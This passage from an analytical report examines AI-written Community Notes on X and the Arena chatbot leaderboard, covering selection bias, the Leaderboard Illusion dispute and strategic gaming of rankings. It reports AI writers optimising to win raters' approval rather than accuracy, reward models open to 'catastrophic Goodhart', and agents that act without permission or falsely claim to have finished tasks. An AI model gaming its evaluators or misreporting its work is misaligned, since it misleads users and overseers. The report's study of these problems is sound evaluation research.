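X and outsiders follow the same rules, but large differences remain, including in cost. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, and raters found about 3,600 of them helpful, or roughly one in 66. DiResta and Mantzarlis point out that X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while an outsider has to pay for both. Posts on X are among the most cited sources in Community Notes, so outsiders can hardly avoid paying to search them. In her own account, DiResta describes this as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

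X's Community Writer made about 40,000 submissions in 28 days, or roughly 1,430 a day. One account may make at most 500 a day, so X runs several. Other entrants can do the same, as Li and Bakker did, but a limit on each account does little to restrain an entrant that can run several and keep them all successful.

X also chose how steeply quotas rise with success, what a writer must achieve to see posts early, and whether deleted notes count as failures. All of these choices suit a large, fast entrant that deletes its weak notes. They also save raters' time, which is a good reason to make them, and a neutral operator might well have made the same ones. There is no evidence that X made them to help itself, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did, and this doubt would not arise if X had no entrant of its own.

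X's published comparison leaves open whether the Community Writer's notes are better than those of other AI writers. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, the Community Writer had a higher success rate than the other AI writers combined, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.037). Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for cost or for which feeds each writer used. They plan to build a forum to compare writing methods directly.

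Concentration among AI writers is a risk whoever owns the accounts. R Street warned in June that a few large AI operators could introduce a consistent slant, and that many corrections would disappear if those operators stopped. At the time, nobody outside X seems to have known that X itself was the largest operator. Raters would probably notice a crude partisan slant, but they would find it much harder to notice which posts an AI writer had skipped, because they can only rate notes that have been proposed.

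### Accurate notes that never appeared

On subjects that divide people, a correct note can fail no matter how well an entrant writes it. A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election is an unusually clear example, because anyone could check it against public records. On 3 June 2026 the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, then 60 seconds later added the votes for a second group, which included the conservative Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot during that minute, and it spread as proof that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes. He had received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main opponents.

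In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts spreading a rumour about the election. The posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the rumour, including 13 that AI writers had produced without human help. X showed none of the 51, because raters were deadlocked even though the notes had plenty of ratings. The rule that blocked these accurate notes also blocked eight that defended the rumour. It blocked a mistaken draft from X's Collaborative Notes too, which had confirmed that the screenshot was real without checking what it meant.

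DiResta concludes that when one political camp is motivated to believe a claim, its disbelief can block a basic fact-check. An AI writer can do little about this. The Los Angeles notes cited the county's own results, and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration had publicly called the claim false. DiResta still supports the programme, and thinks it works very well for scams, miracle cures and out-of-context videos.

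R Street's figures are more encouraging, at least on average. X showed 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects, compared with 5.7% of human ones, and R Street infers that AI can extend corrections to contested topics. But notes count as political if they contain certain keywords, so the category ranges from misdated photographs of politicians to allegations of a stolen election. AI writers may be better at writing notes that both sides accept, or better at finding political posts on which both sides could agree, and the overall rate cannot distinguish between these explanations.

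AI writers also have trouble finding facts in time. DiResta's own writer often cannot read state and local government websites because they block automated visitors, so it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. That delay matters most on election day, when officials are too busy to answer rumours and a post may do most of its damage within hours.

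These failures left most falsehoods about the midterms uncorrected. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, looked for posts on X that made false claims about the November 2026 elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 of the posts carried a note and 93.1% did not, which implies a sample of just under 190. The figures do not separate posts with accurate notes awaiting approval from posts with no notes at all, so we cannot tell whether the writers or the raters were the main obstacle.

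At least four of the false claims came from Elon Musk, who owns X, and none of those had a visible note. The operator's two roles could matter here. X publishes the proposed notes and the list of its own accounts, so an outsider could check whether the Community Writer had tried to correct Musk.

The pattern predates the AI writers' dominance. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The trust consensus paradox* examined notes on roughly 27,000 posts and found that about half concerned soft news such as culture and lifestyle. Accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished.

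### Has anyone checked whether the AI notes are true?

Apparently nobody has published an independent accuracy check of a representative sample of AI-written notes. R Street, Li and Bakker, and Miller and colleagues all measure success by raters' decisions, which the AI writers are trying to win. A writer that got better at persuading raters of something false would therefore appear to have improved in all three studies.

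The best check of the notes' accuracy predates AI writers. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study in which reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, assessed a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. This is good evidence that the programme could produce reliable notes on a subject with plenty of authoritative research, when its writers were not training software on raters' verdicts. Laprevotte's November 2026 survey of the field still relies on this study and on an earlier comparison between volunteers' notes and professional fact-checks.

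There is also evidence that raters sometimes approve errors. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used a system of language models to check whether health notes were correct before asking whether they were helpful. The system found 89 notes that it considered relevant but wrong and that people had judged helpful. After two human experts reviewed these notes, the researchers concluded that voters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. Because the notes were selected for being suspect, they are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. They do show that raters can approve inaccurate notes, which would help an AI writer whose prose is polished.

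Li and Bakker's data suggest that the AI notes' advantage may lie in sourcing and tone more than in accuracy. In giving reasons for their verdicts, raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes on the same posts (58.2% against 51.2%). When they had complaints, they were less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased. But they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%), a difference that chance could explain. The websites cited in AI notes also had somewhat higher reliability ratings from outside evaluators, although a note can misread a reliable source.

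CJR's analysis found false AI notes, mostly among those that raters had rejected. One put the end of Donald Trump's presidency in January 2021, even though he was serving a second term, and another described him as a private citizen. Such obvious errors are the easiest for volunteers to catch.

A proposed note can cause harm even if it is rejected. In October 2025, the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston, wrongly claiming that the new footage was from 2017. X never showed the note to the public, but contributors could see it while it awaited ratings, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulating its coverage. The AI writer eventually published a correction.

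## How good is the winner when many entries are ranked by votes?

The top entry in a ranking is usually good, but probably not as good as its score suggests, even if every voter is honest and no entrant tries to game the result. Every score contains some error, and the highest score tends to be one that error has raised. The more entries there are, the more luck the winner is likely to have had. In 2025 this problem led to a public dispute about Arena, where developers could test many private variants of a model and publish only the one they liked best.

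### From votes to scores

Arena could rank models by the share of votes they win, but a mediocre model would then look strong if it mostly met weak opponents. It instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. The method gives each AI model a score and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects who wins:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

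A program looks for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. The 400 is a convention from chess ratings.

Models with equal scores each win half the time. If A leads by 20 points, the exponent is −0.05, and 10^−0.05 is about 0.89, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.89, or 53%, and it still loses 47 votes in 100. With a 100-point lead, A wins 64% of votes, and with a 400-point lead, 91%.

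The method can also compare models that have never been paired directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time. This assumes a single number can describe a model's strength. If A is better at programming and C at poetry, the result depends on what visitors ask.

Scores from a limited number of votes are imprecise. For a model that faces equally strong opponents with known scores, the typical random error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. This error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for Arena's public ranking, and about 6 points after 3,000. A 20-point lead between two newly listed models could easily be luck.

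Arena therefore shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose margins reach above the bottom of its own. The spread shows near-ties, but it does not correct for a developer having picked the luckiest of several entries.

### Why the winner's score is too high

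We can model each entry's score as its quality plus an error, both in points. The error includes luck in the voting and anything voters like for reasons unrelated to quality. We assume that quality and error are independent and that each follows a bell curve.

The best prediction of quality from the score is then a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of quality and score (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the score (how widely it varies). Because the error is unrelated to quality, that covariance is just the variance of quality, and the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. This gives:

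expected quality above average = score above average × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

The same formula applies to the winner, because someone who already knows an entry's score learns nothing more about its quality from finding out that every rival scored lower.

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A winner that scores 30 points above the average entry is then only 15 points better on average, and the other 15 points are the selection effect. The winner is still the best choice, since no other entry has a higher expected quality.

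At the other extreme, a developer tests several equally good variants. Their true quality does not vary, so the fraction is zero and the winner's whole lead is luck. The table assumes errors with a standard deviation (typical size) of 10 points, as about 1,200 votes would produce. It also shows the results when the variants' true quality has the same standard deviation.

| Variants tested | Equally good variants: winner's score too high by | Variants that differ: winner's score above average | Variants that differ: winner's quality above average |
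|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 28 | 14 |
| 50 | 22 | 32 | 16 |

So testing more variants can produce a better model, but it also produces a score that overstates the model's quality by more. The difference between the last two columns grows as quality rises.

More votes reduce the error due to luck, but not the error due to voters' biases. If voters prefer a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, ten million votes will measure that preference more precisely without removing it.

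### When errors have heavier tails than quality

Extreme values on a bell curve are so rare that they hardly matter. Some quantities have heavier tails, so very large values turn up far more often. If errors have heavy tails and quality does not, a very high score is mostly evidence of a very large error.

Suppose quality still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the chance of an error above a given size falls only eightfold each time that size doubles. If an entry scores 100 points above average, its expected quality is only about 4 points above average, because a large error is much more likely than quality ten standard deviations above average. If the entry scores 200 points above average, its expected quality is only about 2 points above average. If errors followed the same bell curve as quality, the expected qualities would be 50 and 100 points above average.

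Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso called this "catastrophic Goodhart" in a 2024 paper of that name, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once people target it. They studied language models trained to raise a reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If the errors in the reward have heavy tails, the trained model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original, even with the penalty. If the errors have light tails and are independent of usefulness, relaxing the penalty keeps making the model more useful. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, though they warned that future ones might not.

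Voters' tastes could produce heavy tails on Arena if a few entrants found a trick that won far more votes than real improvements could. Luck is an unlikely source, because each score averages a thousand or more votes. Collecting more votes would not correct for such a trick, and admitting more entrants would make it more likely that somebody finds one.

### The dispute over private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, argued that Arena's rules had favoured a few large developers. Its research team included staff of Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, so the complaint came partly from a competitor. The team analysed about 2 million battles (contests between two answers) and covered 243 models from 42 developers.

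Arena's public data left out private variants, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had 43 in total when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. A small company called Reka had one private variant, and academic labs had none. These counts are approximate because the models' answers are sometimes wrong and 14 variants remained unidentified.

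Meta then made one model public, and a version tuned for conversation entered the ranking in second place. If all 27 variants had been equally good, with errors of 10 points in their scores, luck would have added about 20 points to the best score.

LMArena, as the company then called itself, answered the charges one by one in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing raises a score. The paper's summary of its findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the fuller account of its simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replied that the original 100-point figure came from an arbitrary choice of variance. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive.

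The two sides were partly measuring different things. In the paper's simulation the variants differ in ability, so some of the gain from choosing the best one is real. LMArena's 11 points are only the part due to luck, and they fit the theory fairly well. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high, and the excess would be smaller if the variants differed in quality. LMArena therefore has the stronger case on how much of the gain is illusory. But 11 points can move a model up several places when scores are close, and the bias is largest at launch, when a high rank brings the most publicity.

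The researchers also tested Arena itself by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. With errors of this size, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit that noise by keeping the higher score.

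Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which Cohere had considered about equally promising, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that difference may be real. LMArena argued that it is good to help developers find their best model, and private testing may have done that here. The argument is weaker if the higher-scoring version is only more charming.

A rule can also be unfair when luck plays no part. In another of the paper's simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several and publishing the best, while the rival entered only one. LMArena answered that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state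 explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

### Who gets the voters' questions

Each battle also gives a developer a visitor's real question, which can help train its next model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 68 times as much data as the leading academic and non-profit labs.

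Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in as many as 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Private variants also brought in data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to improve the site for visitors, and that the largest labs often had several of them. Its May 2025 policy gave each of the top ten models three times the normal weight in the draw (LMArena, 2025). This is a reasonable way to keep visitors interested, but it gives successful models more data, which may make them more successful. Community Notes has a similar feedback loop, in which successful AI writers see posts earlier.

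Old prompts are useful for training because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training data. An OpenAI model then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

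| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on Arena. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but a match across many models does not guarantee that one model's training gains would carry over in full. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena's data helps a model do well on Arena's kind of question.

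The last charge concerned models that Arena stops showing. The paper counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles without notice, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models. Open-weight models were somewhat more likely to be retired than closed ones (87.8% against 80%). Retirement can distort the ranking because visitors' questions change, while a retired model's score still reflects the old mix. English, for example, fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly half in less than two years. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly. It also disputed the paper's statement that open models made up 8.8% of the ranking, saying the figure was 40.9% if open-weight models like Llama were counted.

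### What Arena has changed since

The May 2025 policy explicitly allowed developers to test several variants. It also introduced a "provisional" label for new models when more than ten variants had been in testing at once, which stayed until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer could avoid the label by testing no more than ten at once, but with ten variants and 3,000 votes each, luck would already add about 10 points to the top variant's score.

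LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records two further changes. In July the company began giving more weight to battles between rarely shown models, so that showing some models more often would not skew the scores. In September it replaced the old label with "preliminary", which applies to any released model first tested anonymously, regardless of how many variants there were.

The new label covers more cases, but the rules don't specify how many fresh votes are "enough" for it to be removed. They also don't state that Arena discards the votes from private testing. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes would fall to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to 3 points after 8,000.

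Arena also tightened its rules on whether the model people test matches the one they can use. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a public score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the two models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena has kept most of the freedom in private testing that the paper recommended ending. The table compares the paper's main recommendations with the later version of the policy.

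| Request in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Present rule at Arena |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score and allow no withdrawals | Developers may withdraw private variants, and only they receive the scores |
| Cap each developer's private variants and disclose the number | Developers may test several, subject to Arena's capacity, with no duty to disclose how many |
| Retire models by clear criteria, evenly across open and closed ones | Arena lists retired models publicly but keeps discretion over which to retire |
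| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments |

The missing disclosure matters most to readers of the ranking, who can't tell whether a score belongs to a developer's only entry or to the best of 27. If they knew the number of variants and votes, they could estimate the selection effect and subtract it.

LMArena argued that private testing lets the public try new models early and influence them. It also pointed out that any model released to the public gets a public score. That prevents a developer from hiding a released model's bad result, but the selection effect comes from the variants it never releases.

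Arena has begun to measure things that votes can miss. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking for factual accuracy, added in July, and an Alignment Index, added in October. The index tracks how often AI agents act without permission, attribute things falsely or wrongly claim to have finished a task. At first Arena relied partly on users' complaints to find these failures. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), it switched in November to language models from several labs, which read each sampled session in full and flag it by majority vote. Arena said it made the change because users often fail to notice the problem. Majority voting limits the influence of any one lab's model, but it does not correct mistakes that the models share.

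### An operator that sells to its entrants

In September 2025, Arena launched its paid evaluation service, which uses feedback from its unpaid visitors. The press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies Arena works with, and all three have models in the ranking.

The business's annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) adds that the chief executive acknowledged that revenue depends on customers' usage and is not recurring. A large customer could therefore cut its spending at short notice.

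In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and that it was taking on this role. It also has a commercial reason to be fair. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note for investors, argues that the business works only if buyers believe nobody can pay for a place on the public ranking.

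None of the published criticism shows that a payment has changed a score, and blind voting makes crude favouritism difficult. But the operator decides how often each model appears, which models to retire, which voters to exclude as suspicious, and how to adjust scores for style. There are good reasons for each of these powers, but an operator could also use any of them to help a customer without outsiders noticing.

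The best safeguard would be for outsiders to recompute the ranking. Arena's scoring code is public, and in May 2025 the company promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from that July. In both of its 2026 policies, however, Arena says only that it releases "a fraction of the data collected from the platform", which it says is enough for anyone to audit the ranking. Outsiders can use a fraction of the data to confirm that the code works, but not to check whether the full set of votes would give the same order. Community Notes is easier to check because X publishes the ratings as well as its code.

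Even with a perfectly honest count, paying customers would have an advantage. According to the January press release, developers use Arena's evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences", and these users are the people who decide the ranking. A developer that buys more evaluations can learn more about what these voters like before it enters its next model.

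## How do entrants adapt to what the judges and the ranking reward?

An entrant that learns what wins approval can either do better work or make the same work look better. It will tend to choose whichever raises its score more for the same effort, which depends on the scoring rule and how much effort each takes.

### Unread books

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models adaptation to a selection rule as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change what Jury sees. For example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it selects students on that basis, parents can fill the attic with unread books.

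Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 50 books, and parents will buy fewer than 40 extra books to secure a place. If the school requires 50 books, any home that started with more than 10 can qualify. If it requires 90, only homes that started with more than 50 can. The higher requirement admits the children the school wants, but a family that started with 60 books has to buy 30 more that it won't read.

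Hardt and colleagues prove that when the costs of gaming a rule are as simple as the price of books, a program can efficiently find a rule close to the best possible. On review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption, that when costs are more complicated, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small adjustment would improve.

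In this game, Jury wants to know what Contestant was like before it made any changes, so every change is a waste. That assumption fits spam filtering, but an arena's operator would welcome entrants getting better in response to the ranking.

### Dividing ten units of effort

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) allow for real improvement. In their model, an entrant divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The judges see the features that these activities raise, but not the effort itself, and a rule turns those features into a score.

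Suppose an entrant has 10 units of effort to divide between quality and polish, and that both have diminishing returns:

approval = weight on quality × √quality + weight on polish × √polish

One unit of effort buys one unit of polish. If quality costs c times as much, one unit of effort buys 1/c units of quality. The entrant gets the most approval when the last bit of effort on each adds the same amount, which happens when:

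effort on quality / effort on polish = (weight on quality / weight on polish)² / c

| Judges' weights, quality to polish | Cost of quality relative to polish | Effort on quality | Effort on polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | The same | 5 | 5 |
| 2 to 1 | The same | 8 | 2 |
| 2 to 1 | Four times as much | 5 | 5 |
| 1 to 1 | Four times as much | 2 | 8 |

The judges have the same tastes in the second and third rows, but polish has become easier relative to quality, so the entrant puts less effort into quality. Language models may have had this effect on writing, since they make fluent prose almost effortless to produce. They have also made research easier, so the net effect could be either more or less effort put into quality.

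Judges usually see only signs of quality, but this example assumes they can see quality itself and give it its own weight. Suppose judges score a fact-check on how well sourced it seems and how clearly it reads. An hour of real research adds 2 points to each score, because a writer who understands the subject finds better sources and explains it better. An hour of piling up impressive links adds 3 points for sourcing only, and an hour of rewording adds 3 for clarity only.

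If the judges care only about sourcing, an hour of piling up links earns 3 points and an hour of research earns 2. If they count both features equally, an hour of research earns 4 points in total, because it is the only activity that improves both, and an hour on either shortcut earns 3. The entrant should then spend all its time on research.

The shortcuts can also take so little effort that no weighting works. If each adds 5 points an hour, the entrant can match an hour of research with 24 minutes of piling up links and 24 minutes of rewording, leaving 12 minutes to raise its score further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule can then induce research unless it sometimes penalises better features. They also prove that if a rule that never penalises better features can induce a given mix of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. When shortcuts are this easy, the operator therefore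 has to change what the judges can see, for example by showing them whether each link supports the claim.

Both models assume that entrants know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to entrants who may not fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect the features. Most entrants in real arenas are in that position, as are people who write for search engines.

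### Copying the winner

Website owners have been adapting to search rankings for decades. They don't know exactly how a search engine ranks pages, but they can see which pages come first. This adaptation is hard to study on the live web, where pages and ranking methods change for many reasons at once, so researchers run small competitions instead.

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017), 52 students competed over 31 search queries, with five students on each query except one, which had six. Each wrote a text of up to 150 words and could revise it over eight rounds. They earned course credit for ranking highly. After each round they saw their rivals' texts in ranked order, but never the ranking method. An exact copy of another text ranked last, and the organisers penalised texts stuffed with keywords.

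The losers gradually made their texts more like the previous winners'. On measures such as the share of query words in a text, they moved towards the winner's value whether they started above or below it. Winning texts also tended to become more repetitive. All but two students won at least once, and most could not hold first place for more than three rounds.

Copying the previous winner worked well enough that its success could be predicted. Raifer and colleagues trained a program to predict which of a round's losers would win the next one, using only changes in the texts and their similarity to the last winner. It classified 87.8% of the texts correctly. Predicting that every loser would lose again was correct for 75.3%.

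Their theory explains why copying makes sense for someone who doesn't know the rule. If texts lie on a line from 0 to 1 with a single best point, and a text at 0.7 beats one at 0.3, the best point must be above 0.3. The loser should therefore move towards the winner, and the winner has no reason to move. The real ranking method was more complicated, but the students behaved much as the theory predicts.

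### Why ranking the best page first can backfire

Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, which puts the page most likely to be relevant first. This works well for a fixed set of pages, but *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) shows that it can leave readers worse off when authors choose what to write in response to the ranking.

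Suppose two authors can each write one page, about either gardening or plumbing, and readers search for the two topics equally often. The numbers measure how useful each page would be, and an author earns that amount if the page ranks first.

| | Gardening | Plumbing |
|---|---|---|
| Author A | 100 | 95 |
| Author B | 95 | 5 |

If the better page always ranks first, A writes about gardening, where it beats B and earns 100. B's best option is then to write a poor page on plumbing. Readers get 105 points of value in total, although they could have had 190.

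Now suppose the search engine tosses a coin whenever two pages are within 10 points of each other. If both authors write about gardening, A expects only 50, so it writes about plumbing instead and earns 95. B writes about gardening, and readers get the full 190. The engine never has to toss the coin, because the possibility of a toss is enough to make the authors choose different topics.

In the general version of this game, Ben Basat and colleagues show that always ranking the most relevant page first can leave readers with as little as half the value they could have had. With two authors, a randomised rule guarantees at least 59% of that value. The randomised rule's advantage depends on authors having different strengths. If they all write equally well on every topic and each page covers one topic, ranking by relevance is as good as any other rule by this worst-case measure.

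Authors may also never stop revising their texts. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) find in *The Search for Stability* that ranking by relevance often leaves no stable set of choices when authors want to rank first but also stay close to their original text. The paper proposes a different family of ranking rules to make the competition more stable.

### When language models write the pages

*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with language models. Each simulated competition had 30 games, and in each game four or five AI authors revised their texts over 30 rounds. The authors ran on small models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and each had a persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. They were given past texts and rankings but not the ranking method, and their instructions discouraged copying.

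Language models reduced the variety of the texts more than human authors did in a comparable student competition. The choice of language model also affected the course of the competition more than the choice of ranking method did, so an operator who adjusts only the ranking may not restore variety.

The experiment probably overstates the difference from humans. All the authors within a competition ran on the same model with the same style of prompt, so they would have written alike even without a ranking. They also had 30 rounds to converge, while the students had seven. A real arena has several competing models, but many of their developers learn from the same winners.

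These authors adapted only by reading past results. *RLRF* (2025) goes further and trains language models on the ranker's feedback to produce agents that compete well over many rounds. X's Community Writer adapts similarly through its approval filters.

### What voters like in a chatbot's answer

Chatbot developers can also see what wins votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena that works much like Arena. The study left out ties and measured each answer as it stood when the visitor voted.

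The table shows how much a typical difference in each feature (one standard deviation) changes the odds of winning. The first column of results accounts only for formatting, and the second also accounts for length and language.

| Feature | Formatting only | With length and language |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
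| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | Not included | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | Not included | +16.8% |

These effects are modest for a single vote. A 19% increase in the odds turns 50 wins in 100 into about 54. But a model that uses bold text in every answer gains a small advantage each time, and even a smaller advantage can change the order of closely ranked models.

The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate because long answers also tend to have more headings and lists. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, found that length mattered more than formatting, whereas bold text had the larger effect in the French data. The two studies measured different things, and in both, the estimate for one feature depends on which others the researchers include.

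Bold text also seems to matter less in longer conversations. In the formatting-only analysis, it raised the odds by 30.1% when visitors voted after one exchange and by 7.4% after several. Visitors who have seen more of a model's work may rely less on appearances, but visitors choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Correcting the scores for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for length and formatting on Arena, partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The correction adds style to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise explains each vote by the difference between two models' scores:

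A's effective lead = (A's score − B's score) + sum of (effect of each style feature × A's excess of that feature)

The program estimates the scores and the style effects together. Each model has its own score, so a strong model that uses a lot of bold text does not by itself make bold text look effective. The estimated effect of bold text depends on whether a model does better than usual when it uses more bold text than usual.

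Suppose A beats B 53 times in 100, a lead of about 20 points, and A's answers have one standard deviation more bold text than B's. In the French data, that much bold text is worth about 30 points. Correcting for it puts A 10 points behind B and predicts that A would win 49 times in 100 if both used the same amount of bold text.

The correction can greatly change a ranking. On Compar:IA's public list in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. These moves are not independent evidence that the correction is right, though they may look sensible to anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model.

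Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and also correcting for length and language lowered it to 0.64. These differences could be due to chance, and the comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, but there is no sign that the corrections brought the ranking closer to ability.

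One possible reason is that good models also format well. If a clear layout is part of a good answer, the correction removes some quality along with the bias. Votes alone cannot show how much of each it removes.

A correction also covers only the features someone has thought to measure. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. Developers may have found another way to please voters, or users may prefer a warmer chatbot. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go along with better answers, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of style from that of quality.

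### The two Mavericks

In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but it was not the one Meta released for download.

LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. In them, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

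The style correction moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so most of the gap between the two versions must have come from something it did not remove. That could have been a charming tone, better answers, or luck from choosing among the 27 private variants Meta had tested. The fall of 30 places was also less dramatic than it sounds, since many models had nearly the same score.

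The released version was a decent model for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at its release, based on benchmarks rather than votes.

Meta denied having trained on test questions, which is a different accusation. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

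Meta entered an experimental version of Maverick in Arena, so people who chose Maverick for its ranking got a different model. This would have been misleading even if the experimental version was better. Arena's later rule that the ranked and released models must be identical addresses this, but a developer can still tune a model for voters and then release that same model.

### Telling improvement from gaming

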